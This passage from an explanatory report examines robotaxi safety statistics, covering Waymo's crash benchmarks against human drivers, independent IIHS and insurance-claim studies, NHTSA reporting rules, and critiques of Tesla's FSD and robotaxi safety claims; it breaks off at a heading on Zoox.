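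In September 2025, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind in Tempe, Arizona, as the Waymo slowed for a right turn. The impact threw the rider in front of a second car, and the rider died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Waymo's federal crash report, republished by Platform Aeronaut, gives the Waymo's speed as 8 mph. The second car's driver fled, but police later found them, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says*.

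In the third crash, in Dallas in 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian at about 35 mph and threw him into the path of a Waymo. The Waymo had been travelling at about 24 mph and had begun to slow when it detected him entering the road, but it still hit him. He died in hospital, and police said nobody was at fault, according to EVwire.

To judge whether this is few or many, a researcher needs to know how many fatal crashes human drivers would have had. The national death rate is only a rough guide. It counts deaths, which outnumber fatal crashes because one crash can kill several people. A fleet's rate instead counts each of its vehicles involved in a crash, and one crash can involve several vehicles. In Waymo's example, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash within 100 miles. A suitable benchmark would count the vehicles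 involved in fatal crashes per mile, on similar streets in the same cities. Waymo says it has published benchmarks of this kind, but it doesn't report a separate result for fatal crashes on its web page because it considers its mileage too low for a significant one.

A rough calculation supports that judgement. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in the same five areas by the end of June 2026, and the national rate implies 3.0 to 3.8 deaths over that distance. The crashes in San Francisco and Tempe killed two people. (Dallas is outside the five areas, so its miles and its crash are excluded.) The exact 95% interval for two deaths over that distance is 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles. The record is therefore compatible with a death rate far below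 the human rate or about twice as high. A better benchmark would change this conclusion only if it predicted more than about seven fatal crashes over that distance.

None of these accounts describes the Waymo as at fault, but that doesn't settle the comparison either, because many of the human drivers in a benchmark were also blameless. A fair test counts either all crashes for both groups or only at-fault crashes for both. If human drivers are at fault in half of their fatal crashes, a fleet no better than them would be expected to have roughly 1.5 to 1.9 at-fault fatal crashes, and would have a 15% to 22% chance of having none.

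A car can also contribute to a crash without touching anybody. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Two minutes later, according to Understanding AI, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nobody died, but even a fatal crash like this would be missing from Waymo's comparison, which counts only crashes in which the Waymo itself makes contact. Police data also leave out vehicles that made no contact, so the same rule applies to human drivers, but it could still favour robotaxis if they stop in dangerous places more often than people do.

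The large reduction in serious injuries makes it likely that Waymo's cars are also involved in fewer deaths. The cars are never driven drunk or distracted, and Waymo designs them to keep to the speed limit. But Waymo's figures for each city suggest two serious crashes in the San Francisco area and one around Phoenix, so two of the three are probably the fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe. Deaths may therefore have fallen by less than the 94% drop in serious injuries, though two fatal crashes are too few to tell.

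### What the arithmetic assumes

All these calculations treat the crash rate as constant, which would require the software, the roads and the traffic to stay the same. In practice, each of them changes. If different versions of the software have different rates, the expected number of crashes is

*λ*₁*n*₁ + *λ*₂*n*₂ + *λ*₃*n*₃ + …

with one term for each version and the miles it drove. A bound based on the total applies only to the average across all versions, weighted by mileage. Suppose the latest version has driven 4 million miles with no serious-injury crash. Taken alone, its record gives an upper bound of 3 / 4, or 0.75 per million miles, which is more than three times the human benchmark of 0.21.

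The calculations also assume that crashes are independent, but a faulty update could cause several in one night. Crash counts would then vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, so the calculated intervals would be too narrow.

The human death rate also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It then rose from 1.11 to 1.37 around the start of the pandemic, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*. At 1.37, a fleet would need about 220 million miles without a death to show that it is safer than people, instead of the 275 million needed at 1.09, even though its driving would be no different.

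### New releases, new cities and freeways

Waymo pools miles from different software releases because dividing them by release would weaken the statistics. It points out that safety researchers often pool several manufacturers' versions of automatic braking, and that recent miles make up most of its total. Pooling is a sound way to measure what the fleet has done so far, but it is less useful for judging current software, because a long good record can hide a recent decline.

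Subtracting older totals from newer ones gives a better test. Waymo's figures imply about 27 crashes with a reported injury between the end of March and the end of June 2026, compared with about 161 predicted by the benchmark. That 83% reduction is almost the same as the long-run 82%. Serious injuries need a longer comparison period. Through the end of 2025, Waymo reported 35 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected, which implies that about 3 occurred. Six months and 100 million miles later, the total was still about 3, although human drivers would have had about 20 more over that distance.

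The count may still rise, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a stationary Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, and Waymo reported that the driver was seriously injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Even with one more crash, the recent record would be far better than the benchmark. Waymo's advantage has therefore lasted through recent updates, but this is weaker evidence that it will last through the next one.

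Old miles also help predict performance in a new city, but a company's own crash rate is probably a better guide than its percentage reduction from the human benchmark. Waymo's rate of injury crashes has been fairly steady, at 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five areas. The human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the reduction ranges from 65% to 90%. The average reduction of 82% could therefore be too optimistic for a city with careful human drivers. Early local results can also mislead. IIHS found 68% fewer crashes overall but 4% more in Austin, where its sample was small. None of the five areas gets much snow, so their records give almost no information about driving in it.

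Waymo's earlier safety record is least applicable to its move onto freeways. Its benchmark covers only surface streets, and the company says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Freeways have few pedestrians and no cross traffic, but speeds are higher and a stationary car is much more dangerous. Miles on city streets are still evidence that the sensors and computers work reliably, but they can't be used to estimate how often people will die in crashes at 65 mph.

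### What pooling can and cannot do

Insurers have long had to set prices for risks with short records, and they often use a method called credibility weighting:

estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate elsewhere

The weight *Z* lies between 0 and 1 and grows as a city accumulates its own experience. If a new city has 1.0 crashes per million miles, the other cities average 0.6, and *Z* is 0.3, the estimate is 0.72.

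*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* extends this method to robotaxis, with separate terms for cities and software versions. Its author, Doyeon Jang, tested the extended method on 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas. The weights on each city's own data ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so each estimate relied mostly on data from the other cities. This partial pooling predicted crashes much better than treating each city alone.

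Jang also tried giving more weight to similar cities, with similarity learned from road layouts, pedestrian exposure and human crash rates. The advantage of this weighting would become detectable only with about twelve cities. It also assumes that places that are alike for human drivers are alike for robotaxis, which may be wrong because a drunk driver and a camera blinded by low sun have trouble in different places.

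With so few cities, the results depend heavily on the model's assumption about how much cities and releases can differ. When Jang used a common default assumption, the predictions for a new city spanned several orders of magnitude. A tighter assumption gave usable predictions, but the extra precision came from the assumption, not more driving.

Pooling also delays the discovery of a bad release. Suppose earlier versions averaged 0.6 crashes per million miles and a new one has 1.2. With a weight of 0.12 on the new version's own data, its estimated rate is only 0.67. An insurer might tolerate that error for a few months, but an operator deciding whether to withdraw the release needs to look at the new version's crashes one by one.

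## What do Waymo's crash records show?

Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes comes from comparing police records of crashes involving human drivers with the crash reports Waymo must send to a federal regulator. The two sources count crashes differently, so the result depends on how well researchers correct for that.

### What companies have to report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has collected reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Its Standing General Order (SGO) obliges companies to report crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company must therefore still report a crash if the software handed over control just before impact. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

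The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It sets two deadlines for a vehicle with an ADS:

- Within five days, the company must report any crash that kills somebody, sends somebody to hospital, sets off an airbag, disables a vehicle so that it needs a tow, or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.
- By the middle of the following month, it must report any other crash likely to have caused more than $1,000 of property damage. Below $1,000, it must still report the crash if the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

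Earlier versions had no such threshold, so companies reported even trivial scrapes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says the threshold was meant to filter out many cases in which somebody bumps into a stationary car. A drop in reports after June 2025 is therefore not evidence that the cars became safer.

The change also leaves a small gap in the injury data. If a driver bumps a stationary Waymo, causes $500 of damage and complains of a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital, the current order doesn't require a report. Waymo's safety page says companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, and Waymo may report such crashes anyway. The gap should hardly affect the figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which the order still covers.

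The order still doesn't require companies to report mileage, because NHTSA uses the reports to find defects and an investigator can ask a company for its mileage later. In its 2026 notice, NHTSA declined to add fleet mileage, saying that the order isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons and that the extra data would increase the burden on companies. But NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and it can reconsider then.

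### Building a human benchmark

Waymo builds its benchmark from police reports of crashes in the counties where it operates. It counts the passenger vehicles in non-freeway crashes and divides that count by the miles people drove in such vehicles on the same types of road.

It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, to match how it counts its own. US police records for 2022 show 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes.

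The next step is to correct for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the correction divides the police count by 0.68. Waymo corrects only the benchmark for all injury crashes, not those for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse in those two comparisons.

Finally, Waymo weights the benchmark by where its cars drive:

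benchmark = Σ *sᵢhᵢ*

Here *sᵢ* is the share of Waymo's miles in area *i*, and *hᵢ* is the human crash rate there. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. For a robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving in the centre, the benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. This weighting is fair because the centre is riskier for any driver, but here it nearly doubles the benchmark.

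The benchmark also changes as the fleet spreads out. Between Waymo's March and June 2026 releases, its San Francisco benchmark for injury crashes fell from 7.25 to 6.71 per million miles, perhaps because the cars did more of their driving in quieter parts of the Bay Area.

### Waymo's results

The table gives the results for Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles up to the end of June 2026, in incidents per million miles (IPMM).

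| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

At these rates, an airbag would have gone off in about 80 crashes, but the Waymo's own airbags in only about 13 of them. One likely reason is that other vehicles often run into the back of a Waymo, and a rear impact is less likely to set off its front airbags.

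Results vary by city, as the next table shows.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes (any vehicle) | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 71% | 77% | 90% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 90% | 84% | 94% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 65% | 77% | 100% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 87% | 92% | 100% |

A reduction of 100% means Waymo had no such crashes. That is strong evidence in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, but weak evidence in Atlanta, where they would have had about two. Los Angeles has the smallest reduction in injury crashes, partly because its human benchmark is fairly low and partly because Waymo's rate is highest there.

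The differences between types of crash are larger. These are the main types that injured somebody:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles colliding side to side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
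| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Without them, the overall reduction would be about 89%. The IIHS data below suggest that in most of them another driver hit the Waymo from behind, but Waymo's page doesn't separate these from crashes in which the Waymo hit the vehicle ahead.

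Secondary crashes, in which a collision between other road users spreads to the Waymo, also show a smaller improvement. Among crashes severe enough to set off an airbag, Waymo had 19 secondary crashes where 30 were expected, and 9 head-on crashes where 13 were expected. Waymo doesn't mark either difference as statistically significant. A Waymo has less control over crashes that other drivers start, although careful positioning and smoother braking can prevent some of them.

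Waymo employees published an earlier version of this comparison in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into 11 types and used the same kind of location-weighted benchmark. In its summary, Waymo reports reductions in injury crashes of 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists, 82% for motorcyclists and 96% at intersections. The current figures, which cover nearly five times as many miles, are almost the same. They include 7 pedestrian crashes against an expected 93. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction is roughly 84% to 97%.

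### The independent IIHS study

IIHS, the insurers' research body, did its own analysis with different methods in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 1,692 SGO records from July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They then excluded about a quarter of these, mostly because a person was driving, the car wasn't on a public road, or no real crash had happened. The excluded incidents included some in which the arm of a parking gate hit the car.

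For each of the remaining 736 crashes, the researchers read the company's description and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, since ordinary cars don't have them. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any cases still in dispute. They judged that 159 crashes were, or might have been, serious enough to report, and 64 of these involved a driverless Waymo.

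Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. The human rate in the same urban areas was 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

This result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers chose to count. Their initial sample contained 372 driverless Waymo crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate. That comparison would be unfair, because people rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. The researchers counted the 25 crashes they were confident about and also the 39 they had marked "maybe", to avoid understating Waymo's crash rate. Without the "maybe" crashes, Waymo's rate would have been 88% below the human one.

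Two checks suggest that their judgement was sound. The SGO data record police involvement in 68% of the crashes they considered reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and only 16% of the rest. Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and injury crashes leave less room for judgement. Another seven Waymo crashes involved injuries of unknown severity or no clear record of injury. Even if all seven had injured somebody, the reduction would be about 72%.

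Teoh and colleagues also separated front-to-rear crashes by whether the Waymo struck the other vehicle or was struck. In two-vehicle crashes, a Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times. That rate was 40% below the human one, but the confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

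The results for cyclists were inconclusive. Waymo's three crashes with cyclists put its rate 19% above the human rate, but the true rate could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to more than three times as high. Waymo's later result of 9 injury crashes against an expected 65 is much better evidence on this point, though it depends on Waymo's benchmark.

The researchers consider their method unsustainable because they had to read every crash description themselves and the number of crashes is growing quickly. They want NHTSA to keep one clear record for each crash and to require every company to report its mileage by month, location and mode of operation.

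### Why the San Francisco results differ

IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo reports a 90% reduction there. Most of the difference comes from counting different kinds of crash. When IIHS looked only at injury crashes, it found a 76% reduction.

| San Francisco | IIHS, all reportable crashes | IIHS, injury crashes | Waymo, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2022 to 2024 | 2022 to 2024 | up to June 2026 |
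| Waymo's miles | 16.0 million | 16.0 million | 82.4 million |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 1.56 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Human rate per million miles | 2.40 | 1.27 | 6.71 |
| Reduction | 35% | 76% | 90% |

The 35% figure may be too low because police around San Francisco seem to record relatively few minor crashes. In IIHS's data, 53% of human drivers' crashes there involved an injury, compared with 43% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. Arizona's lower damage threshold for police reports helps explain the Phoenix figure, but not the gap between San Francisco and Los Angeles, which have the same threshold. If minor crashes are missing from the police data, human drivers look safer than they are. IIHS applied one standard to Waymo's crashes in every city, so Waymo's count wouldn't be missing a similar share.

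The official mileage data may also have affected the result. The estimate of human driving around San Francisco rose from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, while the number of crashes fell slightly. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in how the state reports mileage. Compared with the human rate for 2023, Waymo's San Francisco rate would be 43% lower instead of 35%.

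For injury crashes, the remaining difference comes mainly from the benchmarks. Waymo's benchmark crash rate for human drivers is more than five times IIHS's. Correcting for unreported crashes raises Waymo's rate by a factor of about 1.5, which leaves a factor of about 3.6 to explain. Much of that probably comes from geography. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, but Waymo's cars drove almost entirely within San Francisco during the study. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use.

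Waymo and IIHS also count Waymo's injury crashes differently. Waymo includes any alleged injury, whereas IIHS generally left out cases in which someone complained of pain but then left the scene. This helps explain why Waymo's figure for its injury rate is about twice IIHS's.

Chance could also account for some of the gap. IIHS counted only 25 Waymo crashes in San Francisco, 5 of them with injuries. With the human rates held fixed, the reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 58% for all crashes and from 43% to 92% for injury crashes, a range that includes Waymo's estimate of 90%. Waymo's benchmark better matches where its cars drive, so its injury estimate is probably closer to the truth, but IIHS's result shows that the size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark.

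Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate according to the paper, or 4% according to IIHS's announcement, but it was based on only two crashes in about 555,000 miles. With one crash fewer, it would have been 48% below the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on a comparison that counts liability claims, so it doesn't need police reports. In a liability claim, somebody seeks payment for damage or injury from the other party's insurer. These claims give some indication of who was responsible, which Waymo leaves out of its crash comparison.

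A peer-reviewed study of 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims at all. A fleet with such a short record could have avoided injury claims partly by luck. The follow-up study covered 25.3 million miles and compared Waymo with two groups of human drivers, according to Waymo's account:

| Human drivers in the comparison | Fewer property damage claims | Fewer bodily injury claims |
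|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% | 90% |

The comparison with newer cars helps answer Koopman and Widen's concern about a "risk subsidy", in which modern safety equipment makes up for worse driving by the software. If newer equipment explained most of Waymo's advantage, the advantage should be much smaller in the second row, but it barely changes. The study still has weaknesses. Waymo took part in it, outsiders can't easily obtain the insurance data, and it covers only 25.3 million miles, less than a tenth of what Waymo has now driven.

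### How the crashes themselves differ

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measures what share of crashes are of each type. This requires only a list of crashes, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. The method can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do, because the shares would stay the same if the fleet had twice as many crashes of every type.

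Jang compared SGO reports from all operators for 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers, by more than half. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also lower, at 19% to 56% of the human share. These results are consistent with the large reductions Waymo reports in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but they aren't fully independent of Waymo's findings because most of the driverless crashes in Jang's data were Waymo's.

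In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The difference seems to arise because automated cars rarely hit the vehicle ahead, rather than because they brake so abruptly that other drivers often hit them. IIHS found that, per mile, drivers ran into the back of Waymos no more often than they ran into the back of human-driven cars.

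Jang also used a language model to classify crashes from the companies' descriptions. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang attributes the errors to how companies word their reports, and therefore used the recorded damage to calculate the rear-end result. IIHS's researchers relied on the same kind of description, so the wording may have influenced their view of who caused a crash. It should matter less for their overall rate, which counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

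### Objections to the comparisons

Waymo has an interest in good results, and its employees wrote most of the studies of its safety. Waymo points to peer review and to the data it publishes, which include a list of the SGO reports it counted and the mileage for each area. Outsiders can use these to repeat its calculations. IIHS's study is more independent, though two of its three authors had previously written a checklist for such research with Waymo employees, and IIHS had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures. But Waymo would have to be overstating its mileage more than threefold to erase the 68% reduction IIHS found, and more than fivefold to erase the 82% reduction Waymo reported.

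Critics can also question the correction for unreported crashes, because it is a national estimate and reporting habits vary from city to city. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, down from 82%. The effect is larger in Los Angeles, where the reduction would fall from 65% to about 49%. The reductions in airbag and serious-injury crashes don't depend on the correction.

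A more basic objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Waymo replies that these people are part of today's traffic, so including them shows what happens when robotaxis replace average driving. That comparison suits a city that wants fewer injuries, but a sober, attentive person deciding whether to drive or take a robotaxi needs a comparison with sober, attentive drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. If sober, attentive drivers had half the average crash rate, Waymo's 82% advantage over the average would be a 64% advantage over them. Their actual crash rate is unknown because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo also says that no suitable public data exist for taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

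Both comparisons leave out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened in IIHS's study areas. Waymo's cars and human drivers may also use different mixes of the remaining roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. IIHS had no mileage data by speed limit, so it couldn't adjust for this. Waymo's weighting by location probably corrects for part of it.

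Neither comparison adjusts for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night. In IIHS's data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. This may mean that Waymo does a larger share of its driving at night, in which case an adjustment would raise the human benchmark and make Waymo look better. It may also mean that Waymo's cars have more trouble in the dark. Waymo could help settle the question by publishing its cars' mileage by hour.

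Robotaxis also often drive empty, so nobody inside can be hurt. About half of the driverless Waymos in IIHS's 64 crashes were empty. Jang found an injury in 14% of crashes involving an empty automated car, 44% of those involving an occupied one, and 66% of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in severity between automated and human driving. However, empty cars can't explain all of Waymo's advantage, because airbags go off whether or not anybody is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

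Empty miles also add traffic. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes, but the effect depends on which trips its rides replace. A Waymo has about 18% of the human rate of injury crashes per mile. In California it drives nearly two miles for every mile with a passenger, so a ride that replaces a private car trip has about 36% of the injury-crash risk, a reduction of 64% instead of 82%. A ride that replaces a bus trip or a walk puts an extra car on the road, and could increase crashes even if the Waymo drives better than any human.

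## What have the other operators published?

*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports that by December 2025 only Waymo had released enough public data for a rigorous statistical study of its driverless cars. Waymo employs all of them, but IIHS also found too little public data when it tried to study other operators. Tesla has made the boldest claims about its safety, but most of them concern cars with a human at the wheel.

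### Tesla's three kinds of driving

Tesla's customers use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in their own cars. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road. In June 2025, Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin with a safety monitor aboard, and in January 2026 it started adding cars without one, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*. The first Cybercabs entered commercial service there on 3 September 2026.

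| Kind of driving | Who in the car can correct the software | Public mileage | Public crash record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers using FSD | the driver | Tesla's figures for miles per crash | federal reports, with details redacted |
| Robotaxi with a monitor | the monitor | about 800,000 miles by early 2026 (outside estimate) | 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026 |
| Robotaxi without a monitor | nobody | over 1 million miles by 3 September 2026 | at least 4 Cybercab crashes since launch |

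Tesla's later total of 10 million autonomous miles doesn't fit into this table, because it may include supervised driving.

### How Tesla builds its safety statistics

In July 2025, Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said that a car using FSD was ten times safer. Reuters examined the claim in an investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026). Tesla had counted crashes in which its cars' airbags went off and compared them with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed away. Many crashes that require a tow are too mild to set off an airbag, so the comparison counted far more crashes for human drivers.

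The federal data also included crashes in which airbags deployed. Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan, a former NHTSA statistician, used those instead and found that Teslas using driver assistance went about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, not ten times.

Tesla revised its method in November 2025. It removed miles driven with Autopilot, an older system meant for highways, and its claim fell to about seven times safer, or 85% fewer crashes. But it kept the comparison between airbag and tow-away crashes. If that still inflates the result threefold, the real ratio is about 2.3. Several other choices also favour Tesla:

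- **Age of the cars.** Teslas are 4.1 years old on average and US vehicles 12.8. Newer cars of most makes have automatic braking and other equipment that prevents crashes.
- **Roads.** Customers use FSD mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.
- **Drivers' choices.** People often switch driver assistance off when traffic gets difficult, which leaves the easier miles to the software.
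- **Time before impact.** Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on within the last five seconds, while the federal order uses 30.
- **Missing data.** Tesla acknowledges that poor phone coverage or damage to a car's communications can stop it from receiving a crash record. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal argue, in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Edward Markey (2026), that this could leave out some of the worst crashes.

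The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, wants NHTSA to adopt the five-second limit because a UN regulation already uses it. NHTSA is keeping the 30-second limit to allow for the handover and for confusion about who is driving. The longer limit is the safer choice for finding defects, because a driver who grabs the wheel six seconds before a crash may be reacting to the software's mistake, but it also includes some crashes the driver caused.

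Even if all these problems were corrected, the statistic would not be evidence about driverless cars, because a Level 2 crash record leaves out the mistakes that drivers correct in time. Former Tesla employees who labelled video for training told Reuters they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second because FSD hadn't recognised people in crosswalks. Reuters didn't see the clips, and staff who review selected incidents can't say how common such takeovers are.

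Tesla has a more relevant figure, miles between driver interventions, which it displayed on screens in its Utah office. One former employee said the figure "would go up and down like the stock market". If Tesla published it, along with how many interventions prevented a crash, outsiders could better judge what might happen without a driver. Tesla didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted airbag crashes in federal reports for January to September 2026. It found 414 away from highways, up 186% in a year, and 536 on highways, up 160%. More people using FSD would produce more crashes even if the system were improving. Motorhead says crashes grew faster than mileage, which would be stronger evidence that safety got worse. But the share of FSD miles driven away from highways also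 rose, from 36% to 42%, and harder roads could raise the average crash rate without any change in the software.

### What Tesla's robotaxi reports disclose

For months, Tesla withheld the written descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information. Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro all publish theirs, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026), even though a competitor might learn something from a description about how the system fails.

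In May 2026, the news site Electrek reported that Tesla had refiled its older reports without the redactions. They covered 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor present. At least two happened while a remote operator was driving, and in one of them the operator drove over a kerb and into a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. A crash like this shows a weakness in the service, but not necessarily in the automated driving. Tesla had initially listed another crash as causing only property damage, then later reported that someone went to hospital, according to Particle News' *Teslas Austin robotaxi pilot hits 14 crashes as reports show redactions*.

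The change didn't make the records of customers' cars public. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) still described federal records that were redacted. NHTSA says it has limited what companies may call confidential and continues to review their claims, but that the law restricts what it can release.

Evidence about Tesla's cars without monitors is much more limited. In July 2026, Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business. "Notable" isn't a category in the federal reports, so a minor crash might not count. Even if the phrase means that nobody was hurt, 380,000 miles is too short a distance to prove much. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about 1.4 injury crashes over the distance Tesla reported,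 and a fleet that was only as safe as they are would have a 24% chance of having none.

James (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that the total had passed one million miles by 3 September. Cybercabs then had eight crashes in about two months, Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and that the two that caused injuries happened at higher speeds in tests with a driver aboard. The low speeds in driverless service are reassuring, but calculating a crash rate would require the Cybercabs' driverless mileage.

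None of these statements is a safety case, and none gives the targets or test results that Tesla used when it decided to remove the monitors. Most of what is known about its preparations comes from former employees, who told Reuters that staff spent months filming the Austin service area and training the software on its particular streets. That is a sensible way to prepare for a launch, but it makes a good record in Austin weaker evidence of how the software will perform in the next city. NHTSA is also examining the technical data behind Tesla's certification of the Cybercab (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026), but that inquiry is about federal vehicle standards, not how well the car drives.

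### One crash count, four conclusions

Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in about their first eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). They drove an estimated 800,000 miles in that time, which works out to one crash per 57,000 miles. EVXL compared this rate with three figures for human drivers. The last row of the table adds a fourth, from police records for 2022.

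| Figure for human drivers | Miles per crash | Tesla's rate compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal figure | 500,000 | 8.8 times as high |
| Tesla's own figure for minor collisions | 229,000 | 4 times |
| Estimate that includes unreported minor collisions | 200,000 | 3.5 times |
| Police records, counting every vehicle in a crash | 303,000 | 5.3 times |

The federal figure probably counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles, and correcting that alone reduces the ratio from 8.8 to 5.3.

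The remaining gap is still misleading because Tesla's count includes trivial scrapes. Comparing Waymo's unfiltered rate of 7.4 crashes per million miles with the federal figure would make Waymo look 3.7 times as dangerous as human drivers, although IIHS's matched comparison favoured Waymo.

Comparing Tesla's unfiltered count with Waymo's is fairer. Tesla had 17.5 crashes per million miles, more than twice Waymo's rate, even though it had monitors aboard and most of its crashes fell under the narrower reporting rules of 2025. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% interval for Tesla's 14 crashes, 9.6 to 29 per million miles, lies above Waymo's rate. But Tesla's mileage is an estimate, and the two rates would be equal if it had driven 1.9 million miles. The comparison is a reason for concern about Tesla's monitored service in its first months, but it can't establish how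 the current driverless cars compare with human drivers.

### Zoox

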